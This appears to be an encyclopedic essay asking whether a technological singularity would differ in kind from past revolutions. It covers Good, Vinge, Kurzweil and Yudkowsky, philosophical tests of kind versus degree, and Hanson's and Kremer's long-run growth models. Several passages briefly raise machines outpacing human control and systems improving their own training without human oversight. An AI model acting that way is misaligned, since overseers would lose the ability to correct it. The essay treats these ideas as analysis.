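# Whether a Technological Singularity Would Differ in Kind from Past Technological Revolutions

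## What a singularity is and why it is said to be unlike earlier revolutions

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives technical change faster than people can follow or steer. The most commonly proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. Its expected product is superintelligence, a machine mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has shown that such a period must come, and the people who expect one disagree about what would happen in it, but many of them agree that the revolutions brought by farming, steam and electricity would be a poor guide.

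Farming and industrialisation are the standard examples of a technological revolution, a cluster of linked new techniques that changes the whole economy and way of life. Economists also use the term general-purpose technologies for those that spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Steam engines pumped water out of mines before they drove mills and locomotives. Electricity lit streets, then ran factory motors, and later made radio and refrigeration possible. These changes took decades or longer, and they altered what most people did for a living. The case for treating a singularity as different starts from the fact that people did the inventing in all of these revolutions. Engines and computers greatly increased the physical work and arithmetic people could do, but people still had to think of the next engine and the next computer.

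### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early computers and died in 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend, leaves it unclear who chose the word. The remark does not mention thinking machines. In the essay, it comes just after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science.

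Irving John Good, a mathematician working in Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vinge (1993) quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable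 than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. The argument also depends on each improvement making the next one easy enough to find, which Good did not state in the passage.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his writings, dates his first use of the idea in print to a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later, he presented its best-known version at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He named four routes to an intellect greater than the human one: computers that become "awake", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would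 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, rather than to the industrial revolution. He argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would, he thought, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

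This argument appears to rest on speed, and Vinge saw the weakness in that. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of living. A strongly superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind, but he conceded that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He could therefore say least about the part of his theory that would most distinguish the change from earlier ones. Vinge still insisted that the superhuman mind is essential. He thought von Neumann was describing ordinary progress, which without such a mind would bring only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

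The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed its basis. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period of technical change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the pace of technical progress doubles every ten years. By his estimate, the twentieth century produced about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will produce about 20,000.

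The figures follow if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The twentieth century then comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the twenty-first to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460. The second sum is 1,024 times the first because ten doublings always multiply by 1,024. The same curve therefore puts the twentieth century 1,024 times ahead of the nineteenth, and the nineteenth as far ahead of the eighteenth. A steady exponential has no special point, and the "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil said the world was reaching depends on the scale of the graph. He granted that growth rates would stay finite. He said the changes would only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", and only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

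That last qualification became central to Kurzweil's account. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the singularity as a merger in which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times their natural computing power. Kurzweil kept the date of about 2045. He called the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's current inability to grasp such a radical change, but he expected them to enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt, whereas Vinge had announced the end of the human era.

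### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mixing several ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three ideas, including accelerating change and the intelligence explosion. Accelerating change, Kurzweil's idea, is the claim that technology feeds on itself, so future change will be greater than the recent past suggests. In its strong form, change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The intelligence explosion, Good's idea, is the claim that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical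 limits.

Yudkowsky named the remaining idea the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole from behind which no light escapes, and he credited it to Vinge. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Once something smarter produces it, he wrote, the future will show "a difference-in-kind that goes beyond amazing shiny gadgets". The strong form adds that nobody can predict that future at all, since to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (A spectator who cannot foresee its moves can still foresee that it will win, which already weakens the strong form.)

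Yudkowsky argues that the modest versions of these claims support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the state of the world in 2099. Under the strong event horizon claim, the forecast is impossible because it requires outguessing a mind greater than one's own. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is wrong because progress should speed up once it depends on transistors instead of neurons. Kurzweil is open to this charge. In questions and answers about his *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares the singularity to an event horizon that people find it hard to see beyond and describes machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles. Yet he also gives the year of the singularity and predicts that the machines built that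 year will be one billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

The comparison with past revolutions depends heavily on which meaning of "singularity" is used. Accelerating change puts the singularity on the same curve as the steam engine, so it gives no reason by itself to expect a break. The other two ideas both give the same reason to expect one, which is that a new kind of mind takes over the work that brains have done.

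Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited a 2013 collection of essays on the singularity, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of it share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. What accelerates is intelligence for Good, computation per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic growth for others. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may last hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond the human range that IQ scores no longer measure anything. Eden also warned that "singularity" refers to two scenarios nearly opposite in mood, one in which machines outgrow people and another in which people enhance themselves.

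Someone can believe nearly everything the advocates believe about machines and still deny that a singularity would differ in kind, because accepting some of the three elements does not require accepting all of them. Eden describes one such critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who tracks how much energy flows through a given mass of a system in a given time, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. Chaisson accepts that the trend is accelerating and that superintelligence may come next, but he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to think that step more important than earlier rises in complexity.

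### Announcements that it has begun

In 2025 and 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted in January 2025 that the world was "near the singularity; unclear which side". In an essay that June, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that AI had already passed the event horizon. By July 2026 he was saying "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. He uses the language of the event horizon to describe accelerating change. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. The claim that the singularity has arrived is compatible with any of the three meanings of the term.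 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the change is still ahead.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest statement on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told economists and policymakers that "the singularity is here", by which he meant that AI is speeding up science as a whole until people find it hard to keep pace (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He cited proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses and drug candidates designed with AI, machines that operate laboratory equipment, and Anthropic researchers who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expected general-purpose technologies to arrive more often.

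Clark quoted Vinge, but most of the evidence in his lecture shows acceleration, with more revolutions of a familiar sort coming closer together. The volume of code is a loose measure of discovery, and Clark acknowledged that he is helping to cause the events he describes. Vinge listed signs to expect on the way to the singularity, including automation of ever higher kinds of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. Clark's evidence fits those signs better than it fits the runaway itself. In the autumn of 2026, the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future reviewed much the same news. Its writer, who is outside the companies, said he did not know whether a singularity was near and worried more about what large numbers of AI agents might do in the next few years.

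### The claim in four parts

Besides the definitions based on speed, there is one based on what people would be able to do. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing Humanity*, described a world without illness or hunger, where almost any product is available on demand and people live as long as they choose, and wrote that the coming of such a world "is, in essence, the Singularity". The belief that a singularity would be unlike every earlier revolution draws on both kinds of definition. It has four parts, and writers differ in how strongly they assert them.

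Nearly every advocate of the singularity holds that machines would replace the human inventor. Good called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, and Kurzweil describes a point at which machine intelligence has access to its own design.

A second part is that whoever possessed such machines would need nobody else and could live away from Earth. The sources for this are thinner. Vinge passed on a remark by Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, that governments with such technology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Kurzweil forecast table-top devices that make just about anything from cheap raw materials, powered by solar panels that need only 0.03 per cent of the sunlight falling on the Earth. His 2005 book also has a passage headed "Expanding Beyond the Solar System", and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted space colonisation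 in *Mind Children* in 1988. One can infer from these sources together that a small group with clever enough machines would need no workers, suppliers or home planet, but neither Drexler's remark nor Kurzweil's forecast of the devices establishes this alone.

A singularity is also said to bring complete control of matter through atomically precise manufacturing, which builds objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Kurzweil expected this technique in the 2020s, and the abstract of his 2024 book in Faith Tech Hub's *About The Singularity Is Nearer* still lists "rebuilding the world atom by atom". He usually writes of making "almost any" or "virtually any" product, which falls short of complete control.

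The last part is complete control of the genome. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that biotechnology was already providing the means to change a living person's genes, so that there would be "not just designer babies but designer baby boomers". He pointed to RNA interference, which switches chosen genes off, and to gene therapy, which adds new ones. His example was an experiment in which researchers blocked a single fat-storage gene in mice, which then ate heavily, stayed thin and lived 20 per cent longer. Blocking one gene in mice is far short of controlling a whole genome. He also expected the biotechnology revolution to peak in the 2010s, when medicine would be able to overcome most major diseases, but heart disease and cancer were still among the leading causes of death at the end of that decade.

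Kurzweil calls genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he means human-level AI) three overlapping revolutions. He expected control of genes in the 2010s, control of matter in the 2020s, human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, and the singularity only in 2045. Control of genes and matter would therefore come before the singularity and would not depend on superintelligence. Good's reasoning implies that they would come after it, as the work of better inventors. Vinge would not have counted them as a singularity without a superhuman mind behind them. Whether a singularity would differ from earlier revolutions therefore largely depends on whether machines take over invention. If they do not, any mastery of matter or the genome will come from human research and at its pace, as steam and electricity did.

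## How to tell a difference in kind from a difference in degree

A takeover of invention by machines would set a singularity apart from steam and electricity only if it counts as a difference in kind. People often use that phrase for any very large difference. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020), in *Intellect*, gave it a stricter meaning while asking whether people differ from other animals in kind or only in degree. (The date is that of a reprint. He had already drawn the distinction in a book of 1967.)

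On Adler's account, two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more makes an observer surer of the difference without making it greater. Things that differ in kind can also share properties and differ in degree in those, so a long list of what steam engines and thinking machines have in common would not settle whether they differ in kind.

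This definition is too broad on its own. Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a conference paper on Adler's book, pointed out that a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. By that standard every technological revolution differs in kind from every other, since printing uses type and farming doesn't. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) calls AI qualitatively different from industrialisation because AI automates thinking, whereas engines automated physical labour. That may well be true, but the paper also describes farming as a biological transformation and industry as a physical one, so by the same reasoning those two differ in kind from each other. Anyone who claims that a singularity would differ in kind from all past revolutions has to name a test that it would pass and that no earlier revolution passes.

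### How more becomes different

In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Friedrich Engels defended Hegel's principle that a change in quantity, past a certain point, becomes a change in quality. This principle makes the distinction between kind and degree harder to apply. Water stays liquid as it warms or cools between 0 and 100°C, but it turns to ice at one end of that range and steam at the other. Engels found the same pattern in Marx's account of capital. Suppose that labourers work twelve hours a day, eight to produce the value of their wages and four to produce a surplus for the employer. An employer with two labourers collects eight hours of surplus, enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and invest an equal amount, he needs 32 hours of surplus, which takes eight labourers. Marx held that a sum of money below some such minimum cannot become capital.

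Engels took one of his examples from Napoleon, who judged that two Mamelukes, the best horsemen of their time, were more than a match for three French cavalrymen. A hundred of each were evenly matched, and 300 Frenchmen could generally beat 300 Mamelukes. The French rode badly but were disciplined, and discipline counts for more as numbers grow, so the advantage shifted to them without any change in the riders' skill.

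Physicists who study matter in bulk often see a difference in degree become a difference in kind. Three or four particles have no definite shape, but an enormous number of them can settle into a crystal with a regular pattern that no single particle has. Knowing the laws that govern the parts may not be enough to work out what the whole will do. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance at very low temperatures, about thirty years before anyone explained it.

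Adler also called the difference between ice and steam a superficial difference in kind, because an underlying difference in degree, in the motion of the molecules, fully explains it. A radical difference in kind would have no such explanation. Adler could not offer an undisputed example of one from nature outside humanity, because he expected that somebody would always find an underlying difference in degree. His argument that the human intellect is a radical exception depended, as Economos explains, on the claim that conceptual thought is immaterial. He accepted that a machine able to converse as plausibly as a person would refute him.

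The claim about a singularity should not have to meet the radical standard. Advocates expect machine inventors to come from larger and better versions of existing machines, and so from differences in degree. Even the rise of human beings, to which Vinge compared the singularity, might not meet that standard. A superficial difference in kind is still a difference in kind. For example, people can walk on a frozen lake even if a difference in degree explains the ice.

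Engels gives less help with finding the threshold. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he asserted that the law that quantitative change becomes qualitative holds at every step in human history, but he took his examples mostly from physics and chemistry because quantities there can be measured accurately. A chemist can measure a boiling point, but no instrument measures how close a society is to a change in kind, so anyone who announces that technology is about to reach one is guessing. Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" has the same weakness.

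### Why a blurred border does not abolish the distinction

Nobody can name the year in which Britain became industrial. A sceptic might conclude that industrialisation was only a change in degree, and that any singularity would be too, since each year would differ only a little from the one before.

This reasoning has the form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC (*Sorites Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the standard version, given in Anna Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018), a million grains of sand, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, so after enough removals a single grain must still be a heap. Philosophers agree that this conclusion is absurd but disagree about which step is at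 fault, and some of their answers require changes to ordinary logic. Edmund Burke wrote in 1770 that although nobody can draw a line between day and night, "light and darkness are upon the whole tolerably distinguishable" (text reproduced by Claremont McKenna College).

So the lack of a starting date doesn't count against a singularity, though it makes claims that one has begun hard to check. The opposite mistake is to take a large difference in degree for a difference in kind because the intermediates are missing, which Economos describes as an "apparent" difference in kind. A forager's camp and a steel town look like two kinds of society partly because the comparison leaves out the villages and watermills that came between them.

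### Five tests

Almost any two things differ in kind in some respect, so the comparison needs to be limited to the respects that matter to the argument. Five candidates cover most of what advocates of the singularity have claimed.

A revolution passes the growth test if the economy's doubling time became several times shorter and stayed that way. It passes the constraint test if it removed a limit that had bound every earlier society, and the inventor test if something other than people took over the work of inventing.

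The permanence test requires change that is irreversible and reaches the whole world. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines a change as practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because an attempt to abolish it would very probably kill large numbers of people by disrupting hospitals and trade.

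The surprise test asks whether well-informed people at the time failed to see what was coming.

| Test | Farming | Writing | Printing | Industrialisation | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Yes, on most estimates | No clear jump | No clear jump | Yes | No |
| Constraint | Yes: the supply of wild food | Yes: the limits of memory | Partly: the cost of copying by hand | Yes: reliance on muscle, wind, water and wood | Partly: the need to defeat an army before destroying a country |
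| Inventor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Permanence | Yes, over millennia | Yes, after local losses | Yes | Yes | Yes, as knowledge |
| Surprise | No record | No record | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

Several of these verdicts are open to argument. Greeks lost writing when their palace states collapsed around 1200 BC and did not write again for some four centuries, so a revolution can be reversed in one region even if it is permanent for the world as a whole. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and in 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry could work, so the weapon did not surprise the best-informed people.

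The constraint test is the easiest to pass, because anyone can choose the constraint after the event. The telephone removed the limit on how far a voice carries, but few people would call that a new kind of history. Self-sufficiency and control of matter or the genome would all pass, as the end of dependence on wild food did. To support the strong claim, they would have to remove a constraint that earlier revolutions left in place or tightened. Dependence on other people is the best candidate, since industrialisation greatly increased it.

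The inventor test gives the same answer in every column. Writing and printing let more people build on one another's ideas, and the atomic bomb required governments to organise research on an enormous scale, but people did the inventing. Farming is the closest to an exception, because early farmers did not design wheat. By harvesting and resowing it, they unknowingly favoured plants that held on to their ripe seeds, and selection produced much of the change. Natural selection had been producing new designs for billions of years before there were people. If Vinge was right that human minds then overtook it by running trials in their heads, the rise of those minds passed this test before any technological revolution. This precedent counts in the test's favour, because a test that nothing had ever passed might not mark a real difference.

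Industrialisation passes the growth, constraint and permanence tests and mostly passes the surprise test. An advocate who forecasts faster growth, the removal of old limits and irreversible change is therefore forecasting another industrial revolution, perhaps a much larger one.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe three levels of change that AI might bring, distinguished by breadth and by extremity, the size of the change relative to its period. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI would affect most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and would probably raise productivity generally. Radically transformative AI would also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or reverse trends that had seemed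 permanent.

The examples of the third and highest level are two past revolutions. The scheme has no level for an event unlike either, so it would put a singularity at the same level as the Industrial Revolution. This suits its purpose, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted policymakers to notice that AI could matter enormously without reaching human-level intelligence. Historically, clusters of technologies produced the largest changes, and they suggest AI is arguably unique as a single underlying method that generates a cluster. That would still be a difference in how the revolution came about, and people would still do the inventing.

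### What the economists foresaw

The surprise test is worth examining closely because the word "singularity" implies that prediction breaks down. Industrial growth is the best case, since some very able people were writing about the economy when that growth began.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines entered commercial use, and he knew Watt personally. He explained better than anyone before him why output grows: workers become more productive by specialising, and larger markets let them specialise further. In his example, ten men dividing up the work can make 48,000 pins a day. But he also expected growth to reach a limit. A country that had acquired all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed would have low wages and low profits, and he thought China had stopped growing long ago. He did not foresee that coal-burning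 machines would keep raising that limit.

Thomas Malthus argued in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population, if unchecked, doubles every 25 years, while food supply can at best increase by the same fixed amount in each period. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food, so hunger, disease or restraint would have to limit population before then. This was a reasonable account of the past, because earlier improvements in farming had mostly led to larger populations, but it failed as a forecast for Britain. Between the censuses of 1801 and 1901, the population of Great Britain grew about three and a half times, and average income also rose. Grain imported from newly farmed land overseas helped, and from the 1870s British families began having fewer children, which Malthus's theory gave him no reason to expect of people who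 were growing richer.

David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) made the limit to growth depend on land. As population grows, farmers must cultivate worse soil, food costs more to produce, rents rise, and profits fall until investment stops. Ricardo knew that better machinery and farming methods slowed this decline from time to time, but he thought of them only as interruptions. He also saw more clearly than Smith or Malthus that machinery could seriously harm labourers. In the third edition (1821), he withdrew his earlier opinion that it benefits every class. In a letter that year to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch, he considered the extreme case of full automation: if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour, and only the owners of capital could consume anything.

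The Marquis de Condorcet correctly predicted the direction of several changes in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in 1793 and 1794 and published in 1795, after his death. He expected that a given area of land would feed more people, that lives would lengthen without any definite limit, that insurance would support the old, and that people would choose to have fewer children out of concern for their children's happiness. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him. Condorcet gave no dates or rates, and he did not identify coal or steam as the cause. He extended the past progress of knowledge into the future, as Kurzweil later did with numbers. His optimism led him to correct predictions about food and families, but also to expect that war would die out.

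Industrialisation was therefore only a partial surprise. Well-informed people misjudged how far growth could go, largely because they treated the yield of land as a fixed limit on the whole economy, but they were capable of understanding what happened. Smith could have understood a railway in an afternoon, and by 1821 Ricardo had reasoned his way out of a mistaken view of machinery.

### Whether a singularity's horizon would be of another sort

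Defenders of the event horizon idea think a singularity would be unpredictable for the deeper reason that nobody can foresee the moves of a better player, as in Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue.

Some of this unpredictability exists in every age. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in the 1950s that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, since a person who foresaw a discovery in full would already have made it. Smith could not have described the transistor without first working out much of twentieth-century physics. Foragers faced the same limit, and so does a research director planning next year's work. An inability to foresee particular inventions therefore does not distinguish the singularity from past technological revolutions.

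A difference in speed might produce a difference in kind. Malthus revised his essay through six editions between 1798 and 1826, and governments had decades to pass factory laws. People can correct their mistakes when events move slowly enough for them to understand what is happening. If machines invented things too quickly for that, people would lose control in a way that industrial societies did not. This would be what Adler called a superficial difference in kind, one produced by a difference in degree.

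The more drastic possibility is that people could never understand the results, even afterwards, just as a dog can live in a house for years without learning what a mortgage is. No past revolution left the people who lived through it in that position, so this would be a different kind of horizon. But there is less reason to expect it. Checking a result is often much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, and a machine might be able to explain its discoveries in steps. Superhuman minds would also have to obey the conservation of energy, so people could rule out some outcomes. Still, a person who can check each step of a plan may not be able to tell where the whole plan is leading, so the argument from proofs is weak for plans.

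This arguably makes the surprise test circular, since the usual definition of a singularity already includes change too fast for people to follow or steer. Anything that fitted the definition would pass, but it is uncertain whether any real sequence of events would fit it. The usual explanation for why people would fall behind is that something other than people would be inventing, which leads back to the inventor test.

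### Whether past revolutions are a guide

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularity. He compares AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons, its effect on work to that of industrialisation, and its spread to that of the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. He classes seven earlier upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, as phase transitions, meaning rapid changes that institutions could still govern. Printing helped cause the Reformation, but authorities and readers adapted over decades. Nuclear weapons put civilisation at risk, but most people's lives continued under deterrence and treaties. He expects AI's ordinary effects to be governable, but sees a small chance of extreme outcomes that would count as a singularity.

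The historical record is some evidence against the claim that a singularity would differ in kind from past revolutions. People in many periods have believed that their own upheaval was unprecedented, and societies that seemed certain to break down have usually reorganised themselves. Anyone who predicts that this time will be different should explain why the earlier predictions were wrong.

But seven cases are few. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of success after an unbroken run, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. After seven successes in seven trials, it gives an eight in nine chance that the next upheaval is absorbed and a one in nine chance that it is not. Even this estimate assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute. The sample is also biased, because fewer historians survive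 from societies that are destroyed. Makrehchi counts the Columbian Exchange, the mixing of peoples, crops and diseases after 1492, among the upheavals that states and markets absorbed, but the Aztec and Inca states did not absorb it, and in many parts of the Americas most of the inhabitants died.

In each of the cases that ended well, people designed the new institutions and had time to do so. Makrehchi's list of warning signs includes a change that would remove this condition. He proposes five practical tests for a break. One is forecastability, meaning that AI remains within the familiar pattern while simple scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, continue to hold. This test could mislead, since someone who had never seen water boil could not predict it from a thermometer rising steadily through the nineties. A better sign on his list is evidence that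 systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. None of his seven upheavals could have produced such evidence, so institutions' success in absorbing most of them is only weak evidence that they could absorb one that did.

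## Whether long-run growth shows sudden breaks or steady acceleration

Institutions absorbed most past upheavals because they had time to adapt, so it matters how quickly an economy can change. The main evidence is the record of world product, the total value of what people produce in a year. Nearly everyone who has studied the record agrees that growth is far faster now than in the distant past. They disagree about whether it jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and stayed roughly steady in between, or sped up throughout history, with the two revolutions as fluctuations around a single trend.

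Nobody measured world product before modern times, so economic historians estimate it by multiplying population by income per head. Most people's income stayed close to subsistence until about 1800, so the estimates for earlier years are essentially population estimates expressed in dollars. The series that Roodman (2020) compiled for *Modeling the Human Trajectory* starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each at 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

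### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted formulas to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. The simplest formula adds several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing quantity that starts out tiny makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, then overtakes the rest within a few of its own doublings. Hanson interprets this as a small new economy growing inside a large old one, as farming villages once grew up among foragers.

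In Hanson's best fit, output doubled every 230,000 years under foraging, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The fit also needs a growth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which took over in about 1730 and matches no obvious way of life. Hanson thought it appeared only because the move to industry was gradual. His formula missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average, while the best single accelerating curve missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

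Hanson preferred a second formula, which drops the 58-year mode and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It combines an old economy *x* and a new economy *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), which is ordinary addition when *a* is 1. The larger *a* is, the more abrupt the transition, and when *a* is close to 0 the transition is very slow. Fitted to the data, *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. That makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land while farming and industry helped each other. The doubling times become 224,000 years for foraging, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Industry's doubling time is shorter than the 15 years economists observe because, under this formula, the transition to industry is still under way, and the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part only in 2020.

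Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming it would speed up growth as much as one of the earlier changes in mode had. He included animal brain growth as an earlier mode, with brain size doubling about every 34 million years before humans existed.

| Change of mode | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to foraging | 34 million years | 224,000 years | About 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
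| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | About 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | About 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow almost seven million times larger in a year. Hanson called such suggestions fantastic, but added that a forecast of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

The three estimates agree closely, but they rest on very little evidence. Only two of the three speed-ups concern an economy, because brain size isn't economic output. The rate for foragers depends heavily on two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, and one of them, half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, looks wrong. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that the stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million, more than the 4 million people in his own series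 for 10,000 BC. If the earlier population were 9.65 million, there would be no steady growth among foragers to measure.

The forecast also depends on the formula. Hanson's simple sum gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years from the same data. His announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from two years earlier (1998), gave a range of one month to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he forecast that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, with a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing the current doubling time he quoted, 15 years, by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Only the 6.3-year figure from his preferred formula gives roughly a week to a month.

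The timing of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted through as much growth as one of the two modes before it, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth in another way gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested both formulas using only data up to 1900. The simple sum forecast that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred formula forecast 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. In the abstract of a later revision, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

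Hanson has changed his mind about what could set off another jump in growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, doubted that any single technology could do it. Production needs many things at once, including land, energy, trained people and legal approval, and any one that fails to speed up becomes a bottleneck that limits the whole process. He pointed out that near-free electricity would change little at first, because most of what consumers pay for is its delivery. He thought that all new technologies together might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. By 2008 he thought that machines able to replace human labour in general might set off a jump. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap copies of a capable worker would relieve the most important bottleneck. The machines would need to be only about as able as people,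 so Hanson's jump in growth does not require superintelligence.

### One accelerating curve

In the rival reading, one equation describes growth over the whole of history. If *Y* is the size of the economy or the population, its growth rate is *sY*^*B*, where *s* and *B* are constants. When *B* is 0, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. When *B* is above 0, the growth rate rises with *Y*. This is hyperbolic growth, and *Y* reaches infinity at a finite date.

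Suppose that *B* is 1 and that an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 1 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises as it grows, so it reaches size 2 after 50 years. It is then growing at 2 per cent, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that takes twelve and a half. The economy reaches size 4 in year 75 and size 8 in year 87.5, and every later doubling happens before year 100. An economy growing at a constant 1 per cent would take about 70 years to double each time and would not have reached size 3 by year 100.

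The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason for expecting such a curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He combined Malthus's idea that population rises to whatever number technology can feed with the idea that more people have more ideas. In his model, output is *AP*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is the population and *α* is less than 1 because land is fixed. People have more children whenever they can afford them, so income per head stays at subsistence and population grows at 1/(1 − *α*) times the rate at which technology improves. The model also assumes that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea and that everyone else can copy it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *B* equal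 to 1. Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 from data up to 1960.

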